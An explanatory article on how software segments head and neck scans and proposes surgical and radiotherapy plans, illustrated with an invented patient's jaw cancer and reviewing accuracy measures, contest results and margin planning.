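# Automated surgical and radiotherapy planning from medical images, with head and neck tumour resection as the main case

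## What is in a treatment plan for head and neck cancer, and which parts can software write?

Automated treatment planning uses software to turn a patient's scans into a proposed treatment plan, which clinicians then accept, change or reject. A surgical plan sets out what the surgeon will cut and how they will rebuild what is missing. A radiotherapy plan sets out which tissue will receive what dose of radiation, and from which beams. Automation has gone furthest in radiotherapy, where the plan is already a set of numbers for a machine to carry out. Among operations, those on bone suit automated planning best, because bone shows up clearly on a scan and keeps its shape until the day of surgery.

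Most head and neck cancers begin in the squamous cells, the flat cells that line the mouth, throat and voice box. A smaller number start in the salivary glands or sinuses. The National Cancer Institute's fact sheet *Head and Neck Cancers* lists tobacco and alcohol as the main causes, and human papillomavirus as a cause of many throat cancers. *Global burden of head and neck cancer* reports 947,211 new cases and 482,428 deaths worldwide in 2022. Cancers of the lip and mouth made up 41% of the new cases.

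Millimetres matter in the head and neck because many important structures lie close together. A carotid artery, which supplies the brain, runs up each side of the neck beside lymph nodes that surgeons often have to remove. Nerves that move the tongue, face and vocal cords cross the same few centimetres, and the nerve that gives feeling to the lower lip runs through a canal inside the jaw. The surgeon has to remove enough tissue to clear the cancer without taking so much that the patient loses clear speech or the ability to swallow. Radiotherapy involves a similar trade-off, because the dose that kills a tumour can also dry the mouth, stiffen the jaw and injure the spinal cord.

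If a mouth cancer can be removed, surgery normally comes first, followed by radiotherapy if needed. Radiotherapy is the main treatment when the tumour cannot be removed or the patient is too unwell for surgery, according to *Non-Pharmacological Treatments for Oral Carcinogenesis*. It is more often the main treatment for cancers of the throat and voice box, where surgery can leave the patient without a voice.

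### One patient, from scan to radiotherapy

Mrs Novak is an invented patient. She is 64, smoked for most of her life, and has a sore on the gum beside her lower left molars. A biopsy shows squamous cell carcinoma.

Her doctors order a CT scan with contrast dye, which *Current Concepts of Ablative Surgery in Oral Cavity Cancer* describes as the preferred scan for mouth cancer, and an MRI scan, which shows soft tissue, nerves and bone marrow better. Both arrive as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Each scan is a stack of slices, about a millimetre thick on the CT. A radiologist reads the scans and writes a report. The tumour has gone through the hard outer layer of the jaw into the marrow, which makes it stage T4a, a moderately advanced cancer. *Computed tomography/magnetic resonance imaging for mandibular boundary invasion* explains that shallow erosion of a tooth socket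 would not have been enough for that stage.

During an operation, a pathologist can freeze a sliver of soft tissue and look for cancer cells while the surgeon waits. Bone cannot be checked this way, because the laboratory must first dissolve out its calcium, which takes days. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of contrast-enhanced computed tomography in assessing bone invasion*, the decision on how much jaw to remove therefore depends heavily on what the team could see before the operation.

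A tumour board, which is a meeting of surgeons, radiation oncologists, radiologists and pathologists, then discusses the case and recommends surgery in writing. In the Netherlands, such a board reviews the case of every patient with this cancer before and after the operation, and the patient makes the final decision after hearing its advice (van Oorschot, Hardillo and colleagues, 2026, *Indication adherence and outcome of post-operative radiotherapy in oral cavity cancer patients*). Mrs Novak agrees and signs a consent form.

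Next, someone has to mark which points of the scan belong to the tumour, the jaw and other relevant structures. This step is called segmentation, and radiotherapy staff call the resulting outlines contours. Mayo Clinic's *Using in-house 3D printing for virtual surgical planning* (2025) describes radiologists working with the hospital's own engineers to separate tumour from normal anatomy. Elsewhere, an outside company does much of the work. Software converts the outlines into a surface model, usually an STL file, which a planner can rotate on a screen and a 3D printer can print. The team then plans the operation on this three-dimensional computer model of the patient, by hand or with automation, which is called virtual surgical planning.

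The surgeon now chooses the resection. A marginal resection removes the upper part of the jaw and leaves the bone in one piece, while a segmental resection removes a full-height section and leaves a gap. *Risk factors for local recurrence following marginal mandibulectomy in gingival cancer* favours marginal resection when it would control the cancer equally well, because the repair is simpler. Mrs Novak has tumour in the marrow, so her surgeon chooses a segmental resection. The surgeon places two osteotomies, or planned cuts through bone, on the model, one on each side of the tumour. In the hospital protocol in *Beyond Accuracy*, surgeons and a manufacturer's engineers set the cuts together and leave a margin of at least 1 cm around a malignant tumour.

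After surgery, a pathologist measures the resection margin, the healthy tissue removed around the tumour, in millimetres. This margin can differ a good deal from the planned centimetre, particularly in soft tissue, where the surgeon cuts without a guide.

The standard repair for a segmental gap uses bone from elsewhere in the body, moved with its own artery and vein, which the surgeon joins to vessels in the neck. *Virtual planning for mandible resection and reconstruction* (Probst, Liokatis and colleagues, 2023) compares three sources of this bone. Hip bone is tall enough to hold dental implants well, but the available length is limited. The shoulder blade comes with separate islands of soft tissue, but the patient has to be repositioned during the operation. The fibula, the thin bone of the lower leg, bridges the longest gaps, but it is low in height and has a somewhat less reliable blood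 supply. Mrs Novak's surgeon chooses a fibula free flap, a piece of that bone moved with its blood vessels to replace the missing jaw, and orders a scan of her leg arteries to check that the leg will have enough blood supply without the vessels taken.

Because the fibula is straight and the jaw is curved, the plan has to specify how many pieces to cut the fibula into, how long each should be and at what angle they meet. Probst and colleagues report that surgeons mostly decide this from experience, often in an online meeting with a software engineer. A planning session takes 15 to 60 minutes on average. Once the surgeon approves the plan, it is used to make cutting guides, which are patient-specific templates that hold the saw to the planned bone cuts (osteotomies), and often a printed model of the new jaw and a titanium plate made to fit. Planning, printing and shipping delay surgery, which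 matters because the cancer can grow in the meantime. The delay is 6 to 18 days in the reports Probst and colleagues cite, though the whole process took five business days in *Beyond Accuracy*.

After the operation, the pathologist reports on the specimen. Van Oorschot and colleagues follow Britain's Royal College of Pathologists in counting a margin under 1 mm as positive, 1 to 5 mm as close and more than 5 mm as clear. Mrs Novak's margin is 3 mm, so it is close. The pathologist also finds cancer cells along a nerve, but none in the lymph nodes. The close margin, the cancer along the nerve and her T4 stage are three intermediate risk factors, and the tumour board meets again to discuss radiotherapy.

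Clinicians disagree on how to treat such patients. Among 683 Dutch patients who had at least one of these signs, but neither a positive margin nor cancer in the nodes, half of those with exactly three signs received radiotherapy. The share treated ranged from 6.6% in one hospital to 40% in another, and differences between the hospitals' patients explained only part of that range. Software trained on past decisions about whom to irradiate would therefore learn local habits as well as medical reasons for treatment.

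Mrs Novak chooses radiotherapy. Her radiation oncologist prescribes the dose in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation dose, equal to one joule per kilogram of tissue. In the protocol in *Beyond binary*, the usual dose after surgery is 60 Gy in 30 daily sessions, or 66 Gy in 33 sessions for a close margin. Under this protocol, treatment starts within six weeks of the operation where possible.

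The oncologist outlines what to treat on a new CT scan. The gross tumour volume is the tumour visible on the scan. The clinical target volume is that tumour plus nearby tissue likely to hold unseen cancer. Surgery has removed Mrs Novak's visible tumour, so her clinical target volume covers where it was and the parts of the neck that may hold unseen cancer. Her organs at risk, the healthy tissues that treatment could damage, include the spinal cord and salivary glands. A planning specialist then works out the directions, shapes and strengths of the beams, and the oncologist approves the result or sends it back. The finished plan is a set of linked files containing the contours, the machine settings and the expected dose at each point of the body.

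### Four degrees of automation

The least automated planning software only displays anatomy. It shows the patient's jaw from any side and lets the surgeon drag a cutting plane across it, but the surgeon makes every decision.

Software can do some of the work of outlining anatomy. One example is the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web service from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston for clinics short of staff. According to Court, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access*, the software starts a head and neck case by outlining the normal organs and the lymph node regions that the physician has chosen to treat. The physician corrects these outlines and draws the gross tumour and the highest-dose target, because the software could not yet outline the tumour well enough.

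Once the physician approves the contours, the same service proposes a complete plan for editing. Commercial jaw software does a narrower version of this. *Training of Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery Residents in Virtual Surgical Planning* describes one such program, ProPlan CMF. The user draws a line where the new jaw should run, and the program calculates the size and position of the fibula pieces, leaving the 7 cm above the ankle uncut. The user can then move or rotate the pieces. Newer research systems propose more of the plan and work faster. *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) reports that software made 30 radiotherapy plans from a scan, a prescription and contours in a median of 15.2 minutes each. The system in *One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent* (2026) drafts a new plan from the day's scan when a patient's anatomy has changed, but a clinician requests the plan and gives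 final approval.

Choosing between plans is a larger step, because the software then makes a decision rather than only preparing for one. *From data to treatment plan* describes breast cancer software that chooses between a simple and a complex radiotherapy technique before it plans the treatment. For Mrs Novak, the equivalent would be a program that picked the leg bone over the hip, or radiotherapy over watchful waiting.

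*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting how much the software does separately from how closely people check its work. That seems right, because a hospital can check a fully automatic plan carefully yet accept a badly drawn salivary gland outline with little review. Clinician review is the step at which a qualified person accepts, edits or rejects a proposed plan before anyone uses it. Even advocates of heavy automation keep this step. In a debate by Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026), published in *Parallel/Opposed*, Cardenas argues for as little routine human intervention as possible but still has clinicians set the prescription and approve the plan. Harms replies that planners who seldom work with an algorithm get little chance to learn how it fails.

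### Rules, formulas and learning

Companies use the name "AI planning" for products that work in quite different ways. Some software follows written rules, which anyone can read and object to. *Landmark‐based auto‐contouring of clinical target volumes for radiotherapy of nasopharyngeal cancer* contains a typical rule: if a cancerous node lies in certain regions of the neck, the software expands its outline by 3 mm and adds the result to the target.

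Other software optimises a formula. The planner sets numerical goals, such as a minimum dose to the target and a maximum dose to the spinal cord, and a penalty for missing each one. The program then searches for the beam settings with the lowest total penalty. It does not use data from earlier patients. If the spinal cord is contoured in the wrong place, the program will limit the dose to that place instead of to the cord.

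Given enough past scans and plans, software can learn to outline an organ or perform dose prediction, which means estimating from the anatomy what dose a good plan would give each point of the body. Such software can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but can go wrong on patients unlike those it learned from.

One product may contain all three. For a simple cervical cancer plan, the Radiation Planning Assistant uses a learned model to outline the pelvic bones, follows a fixed procedure to shape the beams around bony landmarks, and then optimises the strength of each beam. Cardenas notes that many of the favourable results for automated radiotherapy came from older systems built largely on templates, rules and optimisation. Those results support automation, but they are weak evidence of how a newer learned model will behave.

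### What a good score means

In most studies of these tools, clinicians rate the output. Clinical acceptability is a reviewer's judgement that a clinic could use a plan on a patient. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, consider the idea vaguely defined and recommend a five-point scale from MD Anderson. Marsilla, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-segmentation of organs-of-interest clinical acceptability & reproducibility framework*, used different wording for head and neck contours.

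| Score | Baroudi and colleagues | Marsilla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Use as is | Perfect, indistinguishable from an expert's |
| 4 | Minor edits, not necessary | Good, within the normal variation between physicians |
| 3 | Minor edits, necessary | Neutral, minor edits needed |
| 2 | Major edits; reviewer would rather start again | Poor, major edits needed |
| 1 | Unusable | Very poor, unusable |

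Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Conditional organs-of-interest segmentation with plausible inter-fraction variation simulation* reverses the scale, so 1 is the best score. Passing scores also vary, even within a study. Court and colleagues accepted a 3 for simple plans but required a 4 for complex ones that are harder to edit. Reviewers also disagree, and while three of the four oncologists in that study found the software's neck node outlines usable, with minor edits at most, in 72% to 100% of cases, the fourth found them usable in 12%. Even human contours don't always pass. When Marsilla and colleagues hid the source of each contour, experts gave the human ones an average of 3.8 and the software's 3.4, and only 78% of the human contours met the study's standard for acceptable.

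If reviewers give Mrs Novak's jaw plan a 5, their score supports the claim that the plan is acceptable, but not that the surgeon carried it out or that she benefited. Checking whether the surgeon carried it out requires laying a scan taken after the operation over the plan and measuring the differences in millimetres and degrees. For radiotherapy, the check compares the planned dose with the delivered dose. Finding out whether Mrs Novak benefited requires follow-up to see whether the cancer returns, how long she lives, and whether she can chew, swallow and make herself understood.

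How closely surgery follows the plan does not by itself determine how well the patient does. The guides may keep the saw within a millimetre of the planned cut, but that cut may run through tumour the scan did not show. The new jaw may sit several millimetres off the plan and still let her eat normally. Probst and colleagues found little evidence on how far the added accuracy of computer planning improves function or appearance. In radiotherapy, the studies that Baroudi and colleagues reviewed had conflicting results on whether differences between contours change even the predicted effects of treatment.

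## How does software find tumours and organs on a scan?

A computer stores a scan as a three-dimensional grid of points, each with a brightness value. On a CT scan, that value measures how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. Segmentation gives every point a label, such as "tumour", "jaw" or "neither". The outline on the surgeon's screen is the border between points with different labels.

Brightness means something different on each kind of scan. CT shows bone sharply, but a tumour in the tongue absorbs about as much X-ray energy as the muscle around it, which is one reason for giving contrast dye. MRI separates soft tissues better and can show cancer replacing the fat in the jaw's marrow. For PET, the patient receives an injection of slightly radioactive sugar, and tissue that uses a lot of sugar, as most of these cancers do, appears bright. PET images are blurry, so the bright area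 can extend past the tumour's real edge. Experts preparing reference outlines for HECKTOR, an international contest in analysing head and neck tumours, therefore leave out any PET signal in the airway or in bone that looks normal on CT, according to HECKTOR's *Lesion Detection and Segmentation*.

### How a network labels each point

Most current segmentation software is based on the network design in *U-Net* (2015). The first half of a U-Net passes small filters over the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge. After every two rounds of filtering, the network halves the image's height and width and doubles the number of patterns it detects. By the end of this half, each remaining point summarises a large area of the original image. These summaries are detailed enough to distinguish tongue from neck muscle, but too coarse to show exactly where a border lies.

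The second half enlarges the image in steps. At each step, the network brings back finer detail from the matching stage of the first half, so it can combine information about what a structure is with exactly where it lies. A final layer gives each point a score for every possible label. The original U-Net worked on two-dimensional images, and later versions apply the same idea to three-dimensional blocks of a scan.

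An untrained network produces meaningless labels. During training, a program compares the network's labels with an expert's outline of the same scan, calculates a penalty for the mismatch, and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce that penalty. It repeats this many thousands of times. The expert outlines take a lot of work. Mayo Clinic's *Time savings of 76% using deep learning automation* (2023) describes a U-Net that labels healthy organs, trained on scans from 490 patients. Staff spent 11.6 hours outlining each patient's organs, or nearly 5,700 hours in all.

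The trained network gives each point a probability for each label, and its designers choose how to turn those probabilities into an outline. In tests on HECKTOR scans, *Adaptive Computation with Conformal Certification* (2026) found that the share of tumour missed can rise rapidly depending on the probability cut-off. Designers also clean up the result. In *HERMES*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) delete any marked lymph node smaller than 500 cubic millimetres, roughly a ball 1 cm across. This rule improved their scores, but it would also delete a real cancer deposit that small.

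Setting up a U-Net for a new kind of scan used to take a specialist a lot of trial and error. In *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019) automated the process with a free tool called nnU-Net. It keeps some choices fixed, including the basic network design, the penalty formula and the training schedule. For others, it measures the training scans' size, the spacing of their points and how much of the image each structure fills. It then applies written rules to decide how finely to resample the scans, how large a block of the scan to give the network, how many layers the network has and how many blocks it processes together. These settings affect one another. For example, a larger block shows more of the surrounding anatomy but uses more memory, so the network can process fewer blocks at a time.

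nnU-Net makes its remaining choices by experiment. By default it trains three versions: one works slice by slice, one in three dimensions at full detail, and one makes a coarse outline and then refines it. It splits the training patients into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then rotates the groups. It keeps whichever version or combination scores best. Without manual tuning, nnU-Net set a new best result on 29 of 49 structures in public contests. Isensee and colleagues also found that entries using the same type of network were spread across the whole ranking of a kidney tumour contest, which suggests that careful set-up matters more than a novel design. The tool is still the usual starting point, and 12 of the 14 entries in a recent liver tumour contest built on it, according to *TriALS* (2026). It does not check whether the expert outlines it learns from are right.

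### Measuring the error

The usual measure of an outline's quality is the Dice score. If A is the set of points inside the software's outline and B is the set inside the expert's, then

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A∩B| is the number of points in both sets. The score is 1 if the outlines are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

The Dice score depends heavily on the size of the structure. If a tumour is a sphere 20 mm across and the software's outline is 2 mm too small all the way round, the outline has a radius of 8 mm instead of 10 mm. It contains 0.8³, or 51%, of the tumour and nothing outside it, so the Dice score is 2 × 0.512 / (0.512 + 1), or about 0.68. For a sphere 60 mm across, the same error leaves 81% of the tumour inside the outline and the score is about 0.90, although a surgeon cutting along the outline would be 2 mm out in both cases.

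The score also does not show where the error lies. An outline that matched the 60 mm tumour except for a missing cap nearly 17 mm deep on one side would also score 0.90. Careful studies therefore also report surface distance, the gap in millimetres between the two outlines. The mean surface distance averages the gap over the whole surface, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest gap. Both are 2 mm for the outline that is evenly too small, but the Hausdorff distance is nearly 17 mm for the one with the missing cap.

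How results are combined across patients can also hide errors. *TriALS* found that pooling all the patients' tumour points gave higher Dice scores than averaging patient by patient, because large tumours masked failures on small ones.

### Organs: faster and more consistent outlines

Software is already useful for outlining healthy organs. Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025), in *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, tested a commercial program, ARTplan, at a hospital in Bergen, Norway. Eleven radiotherapy planning specialists each outlined 12 organs by hand on the scans of the same 20 head and neck patients. ARTplan outlined the same organs, and ten staff members checked and corrected its outlines. The researchers compared every outline with a reference that one specialist drew, two colleagues corrected and a physicist reviewed.

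Outlining by hand took a median of 55 minutes per patient, and correcting the software's outlines took 17, a saving of 69%. Adding ten minutes for processing and importing the files reduces the saving to 51%. The average Dice score was 0.85 for the hand-drawn outlines, 0.81 for the software's and 0.86 for the corrected ones. Two of the 2,629 hand-drawn outlines were in entirely the wrong place, while the software made no unexpected errors of that size.

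The corrected outlines also varied less, with the standard deviation of the mean surface distance falling from 0.59 mm to 0.29 mm. Some of that agreement probably comes from giving everyone the same starting point, which could spread errors as easily as improvements. ARTplan drew the brainstem and spinal cord wider than the staff did, and most of the extra width remained after correction.

To estimate the effect on dose, Søbstad and colleagues made one radiotherapy plan per patient from the reference outlines, then laid the other outlines over it and read off the dose each organ would appear to receive. The average difference from the reference was below 3.2 Gy for every organ. For the highest dose to the brainstem, the average difference was 2.5 Gy with hand-drawn outlines and 2.7 Gy with corrected ones. A clinic would make new plans from the other outlines, but the researchers did not,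 so the study cannot show how much the patients' actual doses would have changed.

Software also saved time in Mayo Clinic's blinded trial, in which radiation oncologists corrected outlines for 19 patients without knowing whether a person or software had drawn them. Correcting the software's outlines took an average of 0.7 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for an assistant to draw a set and an oncologist to correct it.

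### Why tumours are harder

A tumour can have almost any shape and often blends into the tissue around it, whereas a jawbone has a clear edge and looks broadly similar from one patient to the next. Even experts disagree about where a tumour ends. In *Interobserver variability in organ delineation on radiotherapy treatment planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, four physicians outlined cancers in the space behind the nose, and their average Dice scores were below 0.6. The same physicians scored above 0.8 on the brainstem, jaw and eyes, but below 0.7 on small, indistinct structures such as the optic nerves. *A GORTEC survey on low-risk CTV-P2 delineation in head and neck cancers* cites closer agreement for throat tumours on MRI, where 24 radiation oncologists reached 0.77. Software that scores 0.75 on a tumour might therefore be close to the level of agreement between two specialists, although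 the software and the specialists may be wrong in different places.

Some of what radiotherapy has to treat is not visible on a scan, so experts draw much of the clinical target volume from anatomy and guidelines about how the disease spreads. The GORTEC survey reports that agreement on one such target rose from 0.73 to 0.83 after experts adopted an international guideline.

*SegRap2025* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest that included lymph node targets of this kind. The best software scored about 0.60 on them at a hospital that had supplied no training scans. In a study of 108 patients, reported by ecancer, reviewers gave automated node outlines an average of 3.56 out of 4, where 3 meant minor edits. One of that study's authors is affiliated with Varian, a radiotherapy company. The contest and the study used different software and patients, but the same outlines could receive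 both scores, because a reviewer may accept several versions of a border that nobody can see.

Metal fillings and implants in the mouth also cause problems, because they create bright and dark streaks on a CT scan, often across the jaw. Earlier surgery removes landmarks and leaves scars or transplanted tissue that may be rare in the software's training data. Five of the 20 patients in Bergen had already had a salivary gland removed. HECKTOR's organisers excluded some patients who had had a tonsil removed or an extensive biopsy before the scan, so its results are a poor guide to such cases.

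### Results from the HECKTOR contest

The HECKTOR challenge gives research teams the same PET and CT scans to train their software, then tests it on patients whose expert outlines the teams have not seen. Saeed, Hassan and colleagues (2025) report in *HEad and NeCK TumOR (HECKTOR) 2025* that the best of that year's 15 final entries reached an average Dice score of 0.75 for tumours and affected lymph nodes.

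The 2026 contest expanded the collection to about 1,423 patients, and each team's software had to outline the cancer, stage it and predict whether it would return. Wang and colleagues' software scored 0.71 for tumours and 0.69 for nodes on patients held back from the training set, and a combined 0.64 on about 50 new patients. About a quarter of the nodes it marked were false alarms, and its overall detection score implies that it missed about a third of the real ones.

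*BRACHIO* (De Maeyer, Dirks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop. The team's software scored about 0.70 on patients set aside from the training hospitals, but 0.54 on the contest's final test of about 400 patients from three centres, only one of which had supplied training scans. The 0.54 was not the best score in the 2026 contest. A second version of the software scored about the same as the first on the set-aside patients but only 0.47 on the final test, so a hospital cannot rely on a developer's own figures to choose between two programs.

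Fu and colleagues found a similar drop on CT scans of cancers behind the nose. The best tumour score was 0.75 at the hospital that supplied the training scans and 0.57 at another hospital in the same city, although both used scanners from the same manufacturer. The software had only CT scans, while the experts who drew the tumour outlines had also consulted MRI and PET scans.

None of these scores directly measures how well software would outline the tumour of Mrs Novak, the invented patient with cancer of the lower gum. HECKTOR focuses mainly on throat cancer, and its *Dataset Description* specifies low-dose CT without contrast dye. Her team has a CT scan with contrast and an MRI scan, which contain different information from HECKTOR's scans.

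### A comparison from liver surgery

Liver surgeons also work from outlines of tumours and the vessels around them. In *Automated surgical planning with nnU-Net*, Olthof, Fusaglia and colleagues (2025) trained nnU-Net on MRI scans from 72 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute and tested it on 18 others. The software outlined the anatomy, but the surgeon still had to choose the operation.

The software scored 0.97 for the liver and 0.77 for tumours. It found an average of 76.6% of each patient's tumours, with a median of one false alarm per patient. In one patient with four harmless cysts, it labelled two as tumours.

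The hospital then used the software for ten more patients, with staff correcting the outlines before surgery, and the time needed fell from several hours to about 15 minutes. The tumour score for these patients was 0.80, but it was measured against corrected versions of the software's own outlines, which is an easier test than a comparison with independently drawn ones. During clinical use, the software also marked three tumours under 1 cm that radiologists had missed and that a radiologist later confirmed as malignant. The researchers still advise checking every tumour outline against a radiologist's findings, which is sensible because the software can miss tumours and nobody has tested it at a second hospital.

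### How an outline error spreads

Later steps of a plan usually take the outline as given. HECKTOR 2026 made it possible to measure how errors in the outline affect those steps, because staging the lymph nodes depends largely on their number, size and side of the neck. De Maeyer and colleagues calculated the stage from these measurements. With expert outlines, they were right for 96% of patients, averaged across the stages. That figure overstates their accuracy, because the organisers had used the expert outlines to correct the official stages. With their software's outlines, the figure fell to 69%, and their full system scored 64% in the final test. Wang and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 90% to 72%.

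Even a perfect tumour outline can lack information the plan needs. When De Maeyer and colleagues applied the size rules for staging the main tumour to expert outlines, they identified none of the 118 patients with stage T4 disease. Stage T4 is defined by the structures a tumour has invaded, such as the marrow of Mrs Novak's jaw, and invasion can't be determined from size alone.

In radiotherapy, if the tumour outline is 2 mm short, the clinical target volume drawn around it will usually still cover the tumour, but with 2 mm less margin for unseen cancer. A missed lymph node is more serious, because the planning program has no instruction to give it the full dose. At best, the node receives the lower dose meant for areas that might contain cancer.

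For surgery, suppose the software's outline misses the last 4 mm of Mrs Novak's tumour inside the marrow, and nobody notices. Her surgeon places the cut 10 mm beyond the outline, which is only 6 mm beyond the cancer. The planning software calculates the length of the fibula pieces from that cut, and the manufacturer makes the titanium plate and cutting guide to match, so the guide holds the saw 4 mm too close to the cancer.

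## Can software decide where the surgeon should cut?

Software cannot yet decide where the surgeon should cut in head and neck cancer. In Mrs Novak's case, the software measured out a 10 mm margin, but her surgeon chose that distance. The surgeon had also decided that the tumour could be removed and how to reach it. Researchers have automated some of the measurements behind these decisions, and in liver surgery they have built software that proposes where to cut.

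### Whether to operate, and by which route

Surgeons may advise against an operation if the tumour has grown around something the patient cannot safely lose. Near the tonsil, the main worry is the internal carotid artery, which also affects how surgeons reach the tumour. Surgeons can remove many early tonsil tumours through the mouth with robotic instruments, which avoids a cut in the neck. *Deep Learning Pipeline for Automated Assessment of Distances* (Jain, Amanian and colleagues, 2025) advises against operating through the mouth when the tumour lies next to the artery. In 3% to 10% of people the artery takes an unusual course, sometimes behind the throat, which can bring it closer to the tumour.

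Surgeons usually judge the gap between the tumour and the artery by looking at the scan. Jain and colleagues automated the measurement by training nnU-Net to outline tonsil tumours on 96 CT scans and the artery on 60 of them. Another program then finds the shortest distance between the two outlines. This distance averaged 6.7 mm overall, 9.8 mm for stage T1 tumours and 4.8 mm for stage T4.

The software's tumour outlines were on average 2.4 mm from the experts' outlines, which is a large error when the gap is only 5 mm. The program's distances did not differ significantly from manual measurements, but the researchers took the manual measurements from three-dimensional models too, so the comparison mostly tested the distance calculation. All 60 patients had radiotherapy as their main treatment, so the study cannot show whether the measurement would have improved a surgeon's decision.

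When a tumour touches an artery, the surgeon needs to know how far around the artery it wraps. *Computed Tomography-Based Radiomics Using Tumor and Vessel Features to Assess Resectability* describes software that measures this for pancreatic cancer. The program takes cross-sections at right angles to the blood vessel, divides each into 120 segments of 3 degrees, and counts the segments that touch the tumour. Contact in 60 segments means the tumour wraps halfway round. The same measurement would work for a carotid artery, but the angle alone does not show whether the tumour has grown into the artery wall or is only pressing against it.

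A three-dimensional model can lead surgeons to change their planned route even if the software doesn't recommend one. Virós Porcuna (2026) followed 17 patients at Vall d'Hebron hospital in Barcelona who had growths in the parapharyngeal space, a deep area beside the throat that contains major nerves and blood vessels. The team combined each patient's CT and MRI scans into a model, and the models led surgeons to change the planned route for four patients. Surgeons rated every model useful or very useful. They removed the growth completely or with clear margins in 14 patients, and two patients had complications. Every patient had a model, so the study had no comparison group and does not show whether the four patients did better with the new route.

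### What counts as a safe margin

Pathologists call a margin positive if cancer reaches the cut edge, although the British definition used earlier also includes anything under 1 mm. The limit for a "close" margin varies by site. *Current role of artificial intelligence in head and neck cancer surgery* (Loperfido, Celebrini and colleagues, 2023) puts the limit at 1 mm for the vocal cords, 4 mm for the mouth, and 5 mm for the rest of the voice box and the part of the throat behind the mouth. Mrs Novak's 3 mm margin is close by both this standard and the British one, but a 4.5 mm margin in the mouth would be clear by this standard and close by the British one.

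Surgeons plan a wider margin than they hope the pathologist will measure. A typical planned margin is 10 mm. *In-House Manufacturing of a Translucent Three-Dimensional Model and Surgical Guide* describes a team that chose 12 mm because a gum cancer was growing fast.

Rates of positive margins in the jawbone vary between hospitals. Steybe, Fiederling and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning–based CT segmentation of mandibular bone invasion*, report positive bone margins in 6 of 50 Munich patients with cancer in the jaw. *Surgical Margins After Computer-Assisted Mandibular Reconstruction* reports none in 26 patients after computer-planned surgery. The difference can't be attributed to computer planning because the groups are too small and their patients may differ too much.

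*A quantitative comparison of bone resection margin distances in virtual surgical planning* (Pu, Lo and colleagues, 2023) reports that patients with inadequate margins have more recurrences in the mouth and neck and die sooner, and that positive bone margins may be worse than positive soft-tissue ones. Better-placed cuts would not remove all of this extra risk, because aggressive cancers are both harder to clear and more likely to return. Loperfido and colleagues describe a British study of 1,316 patients in which cancer that had broken out of a lymph node was one predictor of a positive margin.

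### Expanding the outline by a fixed distance

The simplest way to plan a resection automatically is to expand the tumour's outline. The program marks every point within, say, 10 mm of the tumour for removal. It then trims the expanded shape where it extends into air or crosses a barrier the cancer is unlikely to have passed. But trimming at an artery or nerve leaves less than the intended margin, so someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. *A Dangerous Region Generation Method for Computer-Assisted Pelvic Bone Tumor Resection Surgery* uses uniform expansion to show surgeons the region their cuts should avoid.

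A saw cuts in straight planes, so bone surgery needs another step. Romanelli, Servi and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic positioning of cutting planes for bone tumor resection surgery*, automated it for tumours in the limbs. The surgeon specifies the margin, the direction of access and the number of planes. The program expands the tumour by the margin and looks for the set of planes with the lowest penalty:

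f = B_cut / B_total + K × (T_left / T_total)

B_cut is the volume of healthy bone removed, T_left is the volume of tumour left behind, and the totals are the volumes of the whole bone and the whole tumour. K sets how heavily the formula penalises leaving tumour. The search starts with 150 possible cutting paths and moves them over 100 rounds towards the best positions found so far.

The plan depends heavily on K. If K were 10, leaving 1% of the tumour would add 0.1 to the penalty, the same as removing another 10% of the bone. The program would leave that 1% behind whenever doing so saved more than 10% of the bone, which no cancer surgeon would accept. A larger K makes such results less likely, but Romanelli and colleagues warn that an extremely large K makes the best solution hard to find. They tested the program on three realistic tumours in the upper arm and shin, and no patient had an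 operation based on its plans.

Engineers at Johns Hopkins University have applied the fixed margin to soft tissue. *Autonomous System for Tumor Resection (ASTR)* (Ge, Kam and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot they built to remove part of a tongue under supervision. *Velocity Optimization via Thermal Imaging Enhances Autonomous Tumor Resection* (Riaziat, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a later version on pig tongues. The engineers projected the outline of a real patient's tumour onto the tongue and had the robot cut 5 mm outside it with an electrically heated tool.

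A thermal camera helped the robot adjust its speed, because cutting too slowly burns healthy tissue and cutting too fast makes the tissue snag. Compared with fixed speeds, adjusting the speed reduced heat damage by up to 52% and improved the accuracy of the cut by up to 59%. The robot made only the cut around the edge of the tumour, not the one underneath. The results are evidence that a robot can follow a line accurately. The 5 mm margin came from surgeons' usual practice, and the experiment did not test whether it was right for that tumour.

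### Why a fixed distance falls short

Cancer can spread further than scans show. Pu and colleagues compared planned and actual bone margins in 35 patients with jaw tumours, 21 of them malignant. Surgeons measured the distance from the tumour to the planned cut on the CT scan, then operated with cutting guides. A pathologist who did not know the planned distances measured the same margins under a microscope.

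For cancers, the average margin was 21.9 mm on the plan and 20.9 mm under the microscope, but the difference varied widely between individual margins, with a standard deviation of 7.4 mm. Pu and colleagues therefore advise planning a 20 mm margin on the CT scan, twice the usual, by adding 15 mm to the 5 mm that counts as clear. The extra 15 mm may be slightly generous, because it allows for errors in both directions and only a margin that turns out too small endangers the patient. It may also be too little for some tumours. One patient with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, had a planned margin of 10.8 mm, but the pathologist found cancer at the cut. Cancer cells had spread between the fat cells of the marrow without showing up on any scan.

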